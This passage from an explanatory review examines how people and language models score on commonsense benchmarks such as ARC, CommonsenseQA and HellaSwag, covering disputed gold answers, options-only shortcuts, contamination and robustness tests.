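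The crowd workers who supplied the human scores for Cosmos QA and CommonsenseQA are also adults, so they may have forgotten some school science. Better pay might reduce their careless mistakes, but it would not help them remember that science.

People could also be allowed to look things up. When Boratko and colleagues labelled types of reasoning, they asked what "a competent student with access to Wikipedia" would need. An open-book test would mainly measure how well people understand and combine facts, whereas a closed-book test also measures memory. The open-book test would be a stricter comparison for models, which have been trained on far more text than any pupil has read.

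Davis thinks that pupils' scores are of little value to AI researchers in any case. A program can be superhuman at one moment and make absurd mistakes the next, so matching the average 12-year-old's score does not mean it has a 12-year-old's abilities. This is a good reason not to infer a grade level from a model's ARC score, but human scores can also show how many questions have an answer that informed people agree on. If careful adults with access to Wikipedia got only 96% of the Challenge Set right, some of GPT-4's 43 mistakes might be due to faulty questions, whereas if they got 100%, all 43 would be real gaps.

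## Why do both people and models miss questions on CommonsenseQA?

Both people and models lose points on CommonsenseQA questions that have several good answers or none. When researchers gave a sample of the questions to new groups of people in 2024, the most popular answer differed from the gold answer on about one question in eight. Models also make real mistakes, but probably fewer than the questionnaire study suggests. Llama 3 scored 60% in that study, while much smaller models score about 77% to 83% in larger tests, and one model reached 91% in 2026.

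### How low are the scores?

People and models both scored lowest on CommonsenseQA in Krause and Stolzenburg's study, where even Llama 3 got only 18 of 30 questions right.

Similar models have scored much higher on larger samples of questions. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) gave 1,000 CommonsenseQA questions to three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The lowest score was 76.9%, from Llama 3 8B, a much smaller version of the Llama 3 model in the questionnaire study. A model with that accuracy would get 18 or fewer of 30 questions right only about 3% of the time, and the larger version should be more accurate.

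*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 70B, the predecessor of Llama 3 70B, scored 80.9% on 115 questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's developers, reports that the newer model beat the older one by a wide margin on most benchmarks, but not on commonsense benchmarks, a category that includes CommonsenseQA. Meta's developers think these benchmarks are probably saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to rise. If Llama 3 70B was at least as good as Llama 2 70B, it had less than a 1% chance of getting only 18 of 30 right.

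Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the best recent scores in *General Decision Models*. They tested decision models, which pick directly from a list of options instead of writing an answer. On 200 CommonsenseQA questions, a commercial model called Jev scored 89.0%, and SII-Decision-27B, which they built from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, scored 91.0%.

| Source year | Test taker | Questions | Accuracy |
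|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BERT, fine-tuned | about 1,200 | 55.9% |
| 2018 | People, vote of five | 100 | 88.9% |
| 2024 | Gemma 7B | 30 | 46.7% |
| 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 56.7% |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 30 | 60.0% |
| 2024 | Llama 2 70B | 115 | 80.9% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 115 | 84.3% |
| 2024 | Yi 34B | 115 | 86.1% |
| 2024 | People, vote of five or ten | 115 | 87.4% |
| 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 76.9% |
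| 2026 | Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 81.1% |
| 2026 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1,000 | 83.4% |
| 2026 | Jev | 200 | 89.0% |
| 2026 | SII-Decision-27B | 200 | 91.0% |

The models in the table answered from what they had learned in training, without looking up facts in ConceptNet as some other systems do. The best of them score about the same as the human votes. The 95% intervals are about ± 4 points for SII-Decision-27B and ± 6 for the human votes, so the test can't show which is better.

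It is unclear why the three models in the questionnaire study did so badly. Gemma also scored lower on Cosmos QA, and GPT-3.5 on ARC, than they did in larger tests, so the wording of the prompts may have been the cause, but Llama 3's ARC score was normal. All three models were weak on CommonsenseQA, apparently on the same 30 questions, so the sample may have contained unusually many hard or faulty ones.

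### Do the answer options make the benchmark hard?

Krause and Stolzenburg suggest that the scores are low because the options are semantically related and because there are five of them.

The number of answer options explains little of the models' difficulty with CommonsenseQA. When Song and Park removed one wrong option from each of their 1,000 questions and retested the same three models, accuracy rose by 4.2 points for Gemma 2, 3.1 for Qwen 2.5 and 1.6 for Llama 3 8B. By comparison, Llama 3 70B scored 33 points lower on CommonsenseQA than on ARC in the questionnaire study.

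The closeness of the options matters far more. When Song and Park replaced the distractors in the four-option version with city names, the three models' average accuracy rose from 83.4% to 99.1%. BERT also improved in 2018 when its distractors were random concepts. Nearly all the mistakes therefore involve a distractor related to the question.

A distractor that is close to the correct answer can make a question hard because the model doesn't understand the difference, or because the distractor is also a good answer. Talmor and colleagues found both kinds when they sorted 100 development questions by what made them hard for BERT. In 23% of them, the answer had to meet two conditions and a distractor met only one. One question asks what you can do on a hot day to enjoy something cool and sweet. The correct answer is "eat ice cream", while "fresh cake" is sweet but not cool. BERT got only 23.8%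 of such questions right, and these errors are real failures of the model, since few people would choose the cake.

In another 31%, the options differed in how specific they were, and BERT's accuracy was 35.4%. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The gold answer is "child's room" and a distractor is "own home", but a toy in a child's room is also in the child's home. Another asks, "Where may you be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop?" The gold answer is "iowa" and one distractor is "town". Iowa produces a lot of pork, but corner shops elsewhere sell pork chops too, and most of them are in towns.

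The Iowa example probably arose because the worker had to write a question for an answer already taken from ConceptNet. If that answer was awkward, the worker could easily write a question that suggested it to no one else. Only one of the two checkers had to pick the intended answer, so a question with no clue to its answer would still pass 36% of the time if each checker had a one-in-five chance of guessing it.

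### Do people agree with the gold answers?

Palta and colleagues came closest to testing people and models on the same CommonsenseQA questions. They collected two kinds of human judgement on 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa, a three-option benchmark about social situations.

In the first task, people saw a question with only one of its options and rated that option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with 3 meaning plausible. Five people rated each option, for a total of 5,000 ratings, and nobody rated two options of the same question, so the ratings did not depend on comparing options. In the second task, people saw the whole question and picked the best option. Five people answered each question, and if no option led by at least two votes, five more people answered it. That happened on 28 of the 125 questions in each benchmark. All the participants lived in the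 United States, spoke English as their main language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They earned $15 an hour.

On 22.4% of the questions in each benchmark, the gold answer did not have the highest average rating. Palta and colleagues call these questions "plausibly problematic". For example, on the Social IQa question about how Ash feels after the retaken test, "proud" averaged 4.8 and "relieved" 4.2, while the gold answer, "accomplished", averaged 3.6.

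Palta and colleagues read all the problematic questions and found that the most common faults were ambiguity and mismatches between question and options. An ambiguous CommonsenseQA question asks what you might do plenty of when you meet friends to watch a film, and they consider "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" all acceptable. A mismatched question asks what someone needs to do if the captain dies at sea, and they judged none of the options ("cross street", "have a party", "experience life", "cross road" and "man crew") suitable. They also read an equal number of randomly chosen questions from the rest and found no prominent fault in the vast majority.

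They then tested nine LLMs on the whole questions, with ten solved examples in the prompt. The reported percentages are consistent with 115 questions per benchmark, probably because the other ten served as the examples. The human scores in the table are based on majority votes, with ties apparently counting as half a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Test taker | Problematic questions | Other questions | All 115 |
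|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | People, majority vote | 70.4% | 92.6% | 87.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Yi 34B | 70.4% | 90.9% | 86.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-4 | 59.3% | 92.0% | 84.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | Average of nine models | 63.4% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Social IQa | People, majority vote | 71.2% | 94.4% | 89.1% |
| Social IQa | Yi 34B | 61.5% | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| Social IQa | GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 81.7% |
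| Social IQa | Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 77.3% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 trailed people by 3 points overall but nearly tied with them on the 88 questions without a problem. Almost all of its deficit comes from the 27 flawed questions, where it matched the gold answer on 16 and people matched it on 19. That three-question difference could easily be chance. On Social IQa, GPT-4 was 4.5 points behind people even on the questions without a problem, so it may have been weaker at judging social situations.

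Palta and colleagues conclude that problematic questions lower LLMs' accuracy more than people's. Their figures support this for Social IQa, where the average model lost 30 points and people lost 23. On CommonsenseQA, however, the average model lost 19 points, less than the 22 points people lost. Individual models varied on that benchmark, with GPT-4 losing 33 points and Yi 34B losing 21.

A single person would probably have scored lower than the vote. Palta and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 for the full CommonsenseQA questions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the five answer positions were about equally common, two people picked the same option on roughly 77% of the questions. If people were also equally likely to pick the popular answer on every question, each would have matched the gold answer 75% to 80% of the time. This rough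 estimate is close to the 74% implied by the original vote of five. By this measure, GPT-4, Yi 34B and Gemma 2 9B did better than a typical educated American, and Llama 3 8B did about as well.

### How many of the questions are faulty?

The 22.4% figure overestimates how many gold answers are wrong. The ratings are imprecise, since each average comes from only five people, who may use the scale differently. "Accomplished", for example, received scores of 4, 2, 5, 2 and 5. The top two options were 1.1 points apart on average, so chance could easily reverse their order when they are close. People who saw all the options still chose the gold answer on 70.4% of the problematic CommonsenseQA questions.

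Rating options one at a time also changes the task. For CommonsenseQA, the highest-rated option matched the most popular answer in a new vote on the whole question only 77.2% of the time, about as often as it matched the gold answer. Some questions make sense only when the options are compared, such as one asking for the best place on a river to watch falling water without getting wet.

A stricter count includes only the 8 of 115 questions (about 7%) on which both methods gave a different answer from the gold one. These disagreements are less likely to be due to chance, because two separate groups of people preferred another answer.

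Song and Park used an LLM, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate the share of unclear questions. They told it to flag only obvious defects in the wording of a question or its options, not to judge whether the gold answer was right. It flagged 18.4% of 1,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, 2.8% of 1,000 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 0.8% of 997 from ARC. Song and Park attribute the high rate in CommonsenseQA to crowdsourcing. They found unfinished sentences, pronouns that refer to nothing, as in "Where did it put it?", and distractors from ConceptNet that make no sense in context, such as "hatred".

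| What researchers counted on CommonsenseQA | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The option that people rated most plausible is not the gold answer | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini found the wording or the options unclear | 18.4% |
| The most popular answer is not the gold answer | about 13% |
| Ratings and votes both went against the gold answer | about 7% |

Song and Park describe the flagged questions as candidates for human review, so the 18.4% is not an error rate either. They could compare their method with expert judgements only on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. GPT-4o-mini flagged nine questions that their other test had missed, but experts had marked only two of these as flawed. Also, a senseless distractor is a defect that makes a question easier, because nobody picks it.

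Still, the contrast with ARC is large enough to be informative. Examiners wrote ARC's questions, and crowd workers wrote those in CommonsenseQA. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to check 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions, and found a similar pattern. Errors were especially common in benchmarks written by crowd workers or generated by programs, and models were less accurate on questions with several errors. The judges were only moderately reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge that can be compared with the paper's baseline, agreed with a human annotator on 82% of verdicts, while always answering "no error" would have agreed on 74%.

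HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark that asks how an everyday scene continues, has this problem too. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 of HellaSwag's public validation questions. The model flagged 8.0% as having more than one correct option and 1.1% as having a wrong gold answer.

Some questions are clear only to people from a particular place. One question that Song and Park reviewed asks what a self-referential book by Kramer might be about. The gold answer is "coffee table", because in the American sitcom *Seinfeld* a character called Kramer writes a coffee table book about coffee tables. Someone who has never seen the episode can only guess, and most of the questionnaire's participants came from India or Germany. If 13% of CommonsenseQA questions have a disputed gold answer even among Americans, a random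 pair of questions would include at least one of these about 24% of the time. That could explain much of the participants' low score.

It can't explain much of Llama 3's. At that rate, about four of its 30 questions would be disputed, and it missed twelve.

### Do models fail where people disagree?

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, tested this on a different benchmark, ComVE, which contains plausible sentences such as "He drinks milk" and implausible ones such as "He drinks apple". They had 244 Mechanical Turk workers judge 2,000 of the sentences, with five workers per sentence. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, one dissented on 497, and two dissented on 254.

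They then gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from each group and compared its answers with the workers' majority and with the benchmark's original labels.

| Agreement among five workers | Share of sentences | ChatGPT's accuracy, workers' majority | ChatGPT's accuracy, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 62% | 95% | 95% |
| One dissented | 25% | 90% | 86% |
| Two dissented | 13% | 70% | 76% |

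If these rates hold for all 2,000 sentences, the 13% on which the workers disagreed most would account for 32% to 40% of ChatGPT's mistakes. An overall accuracy of about 90% would not show this. The 5% error rate on sentences on which all the workers agreed is a better estimate of how often ChatGPT lacked common sense.

Both people and GPT-4 did far worse on CommonsenseQA's problematic questions than on the rest, which is consistent with the findings of Kejriwal and colleagues, although they did not examine CommonsenseQA. The ComVE results also don't show that disagreement causes the mistakes. Sentences that people disagree about may be harder, for instance because they describe rare situations, but still have a right answer.

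### What does a score above the human baseline mean?

If some gold answers are disputed, a perfect score is not the best sign of common sense. Someone who always gave the answer most people preferred would have scored 87.4% on the 115 questions in Palta and colleagues' test. To score higher, a model has to choose the gold answer on some questions where most people chose a different one.

A score a few points above the baseline needs no special explanation. SII-Decision-27B scored 91.0%. If the 115 questions are representative of CommonsenseQA and the model got every undisputed question right, it needed to match the gold answer on only 29% of the disputed ones. If it missed 3% of the undisputed questions, it needed to match on 49% of the disputed ones. A model choosing at random between two about equally good answers would match the gold answer half the time. The majority may also have been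 wrong on some questions, and a model with more knowledge than the voters should score higher on those.

A score of 96% would be more suspicious. To reach it, a model would have to match the gold answer on 68% of the disputed questions if it made no mistakes elsewhere, and on 89% if it missed 3% of the others. The most likely explanation would be that the model had learned patterns in the answer key. For example, it might have learned to prefer the more specific of two true answers, like "child's room" over "own home", or to choose a place that ConceptNet links to pork chops.

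Fine-tuned models can learn these habits because they train on about 9,800 questions from the same source as the test questions, and ten workers wrote most of the full dataset. Even for LLMs that were not fine-tuned on these questions, the training text may still have included the public questions or ConceptNet itself.

Learning from the practice questions can also lead a model to wrong answers. Talmor and colleagues divided the benchmark into practice and test questions in two ways. BERT scored 63.6% when the two sets shared no starting concepts, but only 55.9% when they shared some. The researchers suggest that a model may memorise that "river" goes with "bridge" and then miss a test question about rivers whose answer is "waterfall".

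The evidence so far suggests that general-purpose LLMs had not learned the patterns in CommonsenseQA's answer key, at least by early 2024. Palta and colleagues also compared each model's answers with the most popular human answers. On the problematic CommonsenseQA questions, all nine models matched the popular answer more often than the gold answer. GPT-4 matched the popular answer on 20 of the 27 questions and the gold answer on 16. A model that had learned the key's patterns should match the gold answer more often.

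Social IQa gave a less clear result, with five models agreeing more with people and four more with the gold answers. Among those four, the clearest case was Yi 9B, which matched the gold answer on 19 of the 26 problematic questions and the popular answer on 15 or 16. These numbers are too small to show that it had learned the answer key, but a large gap of this kind on many questions would be good evidence that it had.

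There is no such comparison for the 2026 models. There is slightly less reason to suspect SII-Decision-27B than a fine-tuned model, because Duan and colleagues used no labelled answers when they trained it to give immediately the answer that Qwen3.8-27B reaches after reasoning. But Qwen3.8-27B may have seen the questions in its training.

Disputed gold answers matter less for comparing models with each other, because every model faces the same faulty questions. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four commonsense benchmarks and on repaired versions of them. Three of the four repaired benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order as the originals, including Social IQa, which had been cut from about 2,000 questions to about 1,300. Balepur and colleagues, however, found that dropping questions with writing errors changed the rankings of LLMs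 more than dropping random questions did. Both results can be true, because Gevers and Daelemans's models ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Differences in ability that large can still show up despite many bad questions, while two strong models a point apart could easily change places.

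## Do high scores show reasoning or shortcuts?

Models can answer some questions without the intended reasoning, but such shortcuts account for a modest part of their scores on ARC and almost none on CommonsenseQA. About a third of ARC's questions appear in one large collection of web text, yet models score only slightly higher on those than on the rest. The evidence on Cosmos QA is thinner and older, and comes mainly from a 2019 result in which BERT scored 40.3% when given only the answer options. HellaSwag, a closely related benchmark, has a much more serious problem with shortcuts.

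### Can models answer from the options alone?

One way to look for shortcuts is to delete the question and leave only the answer options. A score well above chance means that something in the options points to the answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this on the ARC Challenge Set, MMLU and HellaSwag with four open models, giving each up to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat the score from always picking the most common answer letter. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, from Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where random guessing gives 25%.

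Song and Park measured the effect on CommonsenseQA too, by replacing every word of the question with a blank marker. Some correct answers are still lucky guesses. If a model can work out a share k of the answers from the options and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/4, so

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

The table applies this to the average accuracy of their three small models.

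| Benchmark | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without it | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (cut to four options) | 83.4% | 26.7% | 2% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% | 10% |
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% | 21% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% | 44% |

CommonsenseQA is probably hard to answer from the options alone. Its workers wrote three questions for each set of three concepts, with a different concept as the correct answer each time, so those three options cannot reveal which one is right.

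In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct endings and an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones, and the difference often shows. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Chizhov and colleagues found utterly implausible wording among the wrong options of 85.1% of the questions. One wrong option, which a model can reject without reading the question, claims that a car seat's colour improves if you use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

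Balepur and colleagues also trained T5, an older and smaller language model, on the answer options alone. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed close to the baseline on ARC. This suggests that ARC's wording contains few patterns that a program could learn from the practice questions, and that LLMs do better on ARC because of what they learned in earlier training.

Stronger models answer more questions correctly from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) report in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without the questions, which corresponds to k = 41%. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested six DeepMind models, from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from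 26% to 57% without the question and from 28% to 79% with it, so the larger models also gained more from seeing the question.

### Are the models cheating or working out the question?

Gemini 2.5 Pro received only the answer options for one question: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It picked the car engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. The hidden question asked which could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle and got the question wrong.

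This is a shortcut in the ordinary sense, but a test taker can also use the answer options more intelligently. Someone who sees four ways to set up an experiment may guess that the question asks how to get reliable results, then answer that question. This takes some of the science knowledge that ARC is meant to test.

In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues looked for both reasoning and shortcuts. They first had the models judge each option as true or false without seeing the others. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than seeing all the options together, so the models were comparing options and not just favouring certain phrases. The researchers then had each model write the question it thought was missing and answer it. They examined 43 ARC questions on which Llama 2 had reached the correct answer after writing a question that the options could answer. In 42% of these cases, its question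 meant the same as the original. When Llama 2 answered incorrectly, its question never matched the original.

One study concluded that models can sometimes reconstruct a question from its answer options, which it calls impressive, but that this does not fully explain their scores. Models that answered directly from the options and models that first reconstructed the question agreed only moderately on which items they got right (a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Surface cues could account for the rest.

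The 2025 study sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC options from three models. Some relied on trivial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what several options had in common or guessed the missing question. The guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Trivial cues were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers.

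A model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked for this in three ways. In one, they planted obvious cues in the answer options and found that the models mentioned them. They still treat the written reasoning as tentative evidence, which seems right, because a model could mention a planted cue and leave out a subtler one.

To separate shortcuts from reasoning, *BenchMarker* (Balepur et al., 2026) counts a question as having a shortcut only if LLMs can answer it from the options alone but guess wrongly what the question was. The second condition cut the share of flagged questions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 83% to 6%. Ten LLMs scored lower on flagged questions than on the rest, averaging 85% against 88% on ARC and 70% against 78% on CommonsenseQA. This is some evidence that shortcuts don't inflate scores on these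 two benchmarks, although flagged questions may simply be harder because their options suggest a different question.

Chizhov and colleagues removed the questions from HellaSwag and found that, on average across ten models, 68% of answers stayed the same. They infer that the question doesn't decide the answer in most items. The 68% figure overstates this, because a model that uses the question will also give the same answer twice when the options alone are enough to find it. Repeated wrong answers are better evidence that a model is ignoring the question. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the same wrong answer with and without the question on 26% of items, compared with 3% for Qwen 2.5 32B when it chose from a visible list. Ignoring the question is therefore mostly a weakness of small models, but too many of the benchmark's answers can still be found from the options alone.

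### Have models already seen the questions?

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training text, so the model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Researchers usually look for it by counting strings of text that appear in both the benchmark and the training text. The developers of GPT-3, for example, searched for shared runs of 13 words. *WinoWhat* (2025), which introduces a reworded version of the pronoun test WinoGrande, points out that this method requires access to the whole training text, which few developers publish, and can miss rephrased copies.

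*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search tool that makes such counts possible on very large collections of public text. The researchers cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word. They then computed the share of pieces that occur somewhere in the collection:

η = (pieces found at least once) / (all pieces)

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. The table gives the share of dirty questions in three collections.

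| Collection | Latest text | Size | ARC Challenge Set | ARC Easy Set | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | 1.3 TB | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| DCLM-baseline | 2022 | 17 TB | 32.6% | 32.3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Common Crawl, one crawl | January 2025 | 9 TB | 11.9% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 2025 crawl contains fewer ARC questions than DCLM-baseline, which is larger and draws on a decade of web pages selected for quality. A model's exposure to test questions thus depends on which pages its developers used and whether they removed known questions, as Gopher's developers did.

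The search covers only the question's text, so a question can be marked dirty even if its answer doesn't appear with it. Across all 24 benchmarks in the study, 83% of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 11% appeared without any answer. A few matches were coincidental, such as the CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated list of sentences.

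ARC questions are more likely than CommonsenseQA questions to have been posted online because they come from real exams. *BenchMarker* found many exam questions on flashcard and tutoring sites. Workers wrote the CommonsenseQA questions for the benchmark, so nobody had a reason to post them for pupils.

Cosmos QA was not among the 24 benchmarks, and the method would not work well for it. For tests with a passage, the researchers searched for the passage, and Cosmos QA's passages come from public blogs. A high count would mean that a model had probably read the stories, which would help it less than having read the questions and answers.

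Having test questions online matters only if it raises scores. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for each question, and GPT-5 judged whether the results contained it. Ten LLMs averaged 90% on the ARC questions found online and 87% on the others. On CommonsenseQA, they averaged 74% on the questions found online and 78% on the others, but so few were online that this difference could be chance. If a third of ARC is online and the whole 3-point difference comes from memory, the average ARC score would be about 1 point too high.

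The true effect could be larger for two reasons. GPT-5 agreed with human checkers only 71% of the time, mostly because the search missed pages that people found, so some of the "unseen" questions were online. A model may also have trained on a copy of the benchmark, in which case it has seen every question and comparing the two groups cannot measure the effect.

Another way to check for memorized answers doesn't require access to a model's training text. Balepur and colleagues gave four models each question with four copies of the correct answer, four blanks or no options at all, and asked for the letter of the correct answer. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well. The models beat the baseline in only one case, and barely. The test would miss a model that remembered the wording of the answer but not its letter.

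Contamination could also explain some of the apparent skill at guessing hidden questions. On ARC, 42% of Llama 2's successful guesses matched the original question, compared with 83% for the 2025 models. The newer models may reason better, or they may have read more of ARC. Balepur and colleagues found no guess that repeated a question word for word, but a model can remember what a question was about without its exact wording.

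### How much do wording and format matter?

A model that understands a question should answer it the same way after a harmless change. Some changes do have little effect. When Song and Park added the meaningless note "(Score: 10/10)" to every question, accuracy on their four benchmarks changed by at most 0.4 points.

When Song and Park replaced the correct option with "No Answer", accuracy fell from 91.4% to 40.8% on ARC and from 83.4% to 32.4% on CommonsenseQA. The models usually picked a wrong option instead of "No Answer", which was now correct. They may choose the best available match without checking whether it is true, or they may have taken "No Answer" for an error in the test, as a person in a hurry might. These were small models that had to reply at once with a single letter, so the result may not hold for models that reason first.

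Scoring formats have misled researchers before. Li and colleagues found in 2022 that choices unrelated to common sense, such as how to phrase the prompt and how to score the options, changed Gopher's results by up to 19%. They also projected that a model would need at least 1.4 trillion parameters to match people on HellaSwag, and more than 100 trillion on Social IQa, WinoGrande and PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge.

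Later results contradicted the projection. GPT-4 nearly matched people on HellaSwag in 2023, and Yi 34B, with about an eighth of Gopher's parameters, came within about 2 points of a human vote on Social IQa in 2024. Better training explains part of the improvement, and the question format probably does too, since Li and colleagues used cloze scoring for Gopher, whereas Yi's prompts listed all the answer options.

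Faults in the questions also lower scores. GoldenSwag is a 2025 revision of HellaSwag by Chizhov and colleagues that was meant to fix bad grammar and poor options. Ten LLMs averaged 78% on the original and 84% on the revision, according to Balepur and colleagues. The improvement came with side effects:

| Share of questions with the fault | HellaSwag | GoldenSwag |
|---|---|---|
| More than one correct answer | 18% | 4% |
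| Options of unequal length | 52% | 43% |
| Question and options that do not fit grammatically | 68% | 79% |
| Shortcut in the options | 31% | 34% |

LLM judges made these counts, so small differences mean little. Still, the revision removed most of the ambiguous questions but kept the shortcuts. The higher scores on the revised version are fairer to models that had lost marks on ambiguous questions, but they are no better evidence that a model uses the question.

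### Does success carry over to new tests?

A model that has learned common sense, and not just the patterns of one benchmark, should do well on another benchmark that tests the same ability, but early models did not. *HellaSwag* (2019) compared models trained on HellaSwag and on its predecessor, SWAG. Training on one and testing on the other lowered accuracy by 12% to 15%. On HellaSwag's how-to articles, which SWAG lacks, the SWAG-trained models scored 28%, barely above chance.

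Those models depended on fine-tuning. For LLMs tested without it, a fair check still needs new questions and people who answer them too.

*INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, presents a test of this kind. Experts wrote 24 story templates without help from LLMs, and a program filled in names, places and objects to produce 5,760 items. In one story, a person either puts down a glass ornament gently or drops it, and the question is what happens next. The four options are the same in both versions, but the correct answer changes, so a model can't work out the answer from the options alone. The program can also always produce items that no model has seen.

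Some stories require one inference and others two, such as whether the ornament breaks and whether its owner will mind. Of 147 adults recruited online, 53 answered the stories with one inference and 94 answered those with two. People and models saw the same kind of story, question and options, and both had an example or practice question first.

In the control version of the stories, people scored about 86% on single inferences and about 70% on double inferences. On single inferences, GPT-4o scored 3 points lower than people overall, and three smaller OpenAI models scored about 9 to 12 points lower than people in the control version. On double inferences, GPT-4o scored 3 points higher than people overall, a difference that could be chance, and the smaller models scored 5 to 12 points lower than people.

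On single inferences, all four models lost more points than people when a story depended on what an object is for or what someone intends, but did relatively better on feelings. GPT-4o lost 13 points more than people on the uses of objects and gained 13 on feelings.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. GPT-4o trailed people by only 3 points, so its result is not evidence that the best models of 2026 trail them. The profile may last longer than the deficit, but only a new test could confirm that.

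GPT-4o did nearly as well as people on the stories but answered only 59% of the background questions correctly. These questions test knowledge that the stories depend on, such as which objects in a story are fragile. Either GPT-4o reasoned well from knowledge it could not state, or the background questions were unclear. Prunty and colleagues did not give these questions to people because they assumed adults would find them too easy.

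The researchers also added noise to the text. At the highest noise level, GPT-4o's score fell by about 6 points with spelling mistakes, about 5 with random capital letters and about 1 with doubled spaces. With random capital letters, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini lost about 11 points more than GPT-4o. A model that relied only on the story's meaning would lose little from this change, so the drop suggests some dependence on familiar-looking text.

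### Do people use the same shortcuts?

People also use cues in the answer options. Pupils who know part of the material rule out options they know are false, look for the odd one out and guess what the examiner had in mind. Teachers are advised to keep exam options similar in length and grammar because pupils exploit the differences. Llama 3.2 1B also uses length as a cue. According to Chizhov and colleagues, it got 72% of HellaSwag questions right when the correct answer was the longest option and 59% when it was not.

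People have also seen some of the material, since the flashcard and tutoring sites that expose ARC questions to language models exist to help pupils practise. A model may have read far more of these questions than any pupil, and it is less likely to have forgotten them, so the difference is one of scale.

An options-only score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Balepur and colleagues (in both their earlier paper and their 2025 follow-up), Song and Park, Li and colleagues, and Chizhov and colleagues all tested models without the question but did not test people that way. If adults who saw only ARC's options also answered about half the items correctly, GPT-5's 55.7% would be unremarkable. If they got 30%, GPT-5 would either be unusually good at inference or have memorized the test.

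Controlling for shortcuts in only models or only people can also create a gap between their scores. The filtering behind HellaSwag made the test harder for models by design. Removing every question that models can answer from the options alone would have a similar effect, since people who use cues in the options would still benefit from them on the remaining questions.

A balanced comparison would give people and models the same tests: the answer options without the question, the same reworded questions and the same spelling mistakes. It would use new questions, or ask people which ones they recognised and leave those out. INTUIT comes close, with new questions and shared instructions, but only models had to read the noisy text. People might also have lost a few points to the spelling mistakes.

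## How closely do models match what people hold to be common sense?

In the largest direct comparison, 25 of 35 LLMs matched people's shared beliefs less often than the median person did. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) scored the models against the opinions of 2,046 people instead of gold answers. The gap was only a few points for many models, and a different prompt reversed it for GPT-4o. Models do worse on differences between cultures. Four leading models from 2025 and 2026 greatly underestimated how much everyday norms vary from one society to another.

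### How can a test work without gold answers?

New groups of people disagree with some of CommonsenseQA's gold answers, and Nguyen and colleagues doubt that common sense has correct answers. They borrow a definition from sociology, in which common sense is the set of beliefs that members of a community share and know they share. People can rely on a shared belief when dealing with others only if they expect the others to hold it.

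The human answers come from Whiting and Watts (2024), *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. They surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, which means few participants could have asked a chatbot for help. Each person saw 50 statements chosen at random from 4,407, and said whether they agreed with each and whether they thought most other people would. Each statement received about 23 ratings.

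| Source of the statements | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
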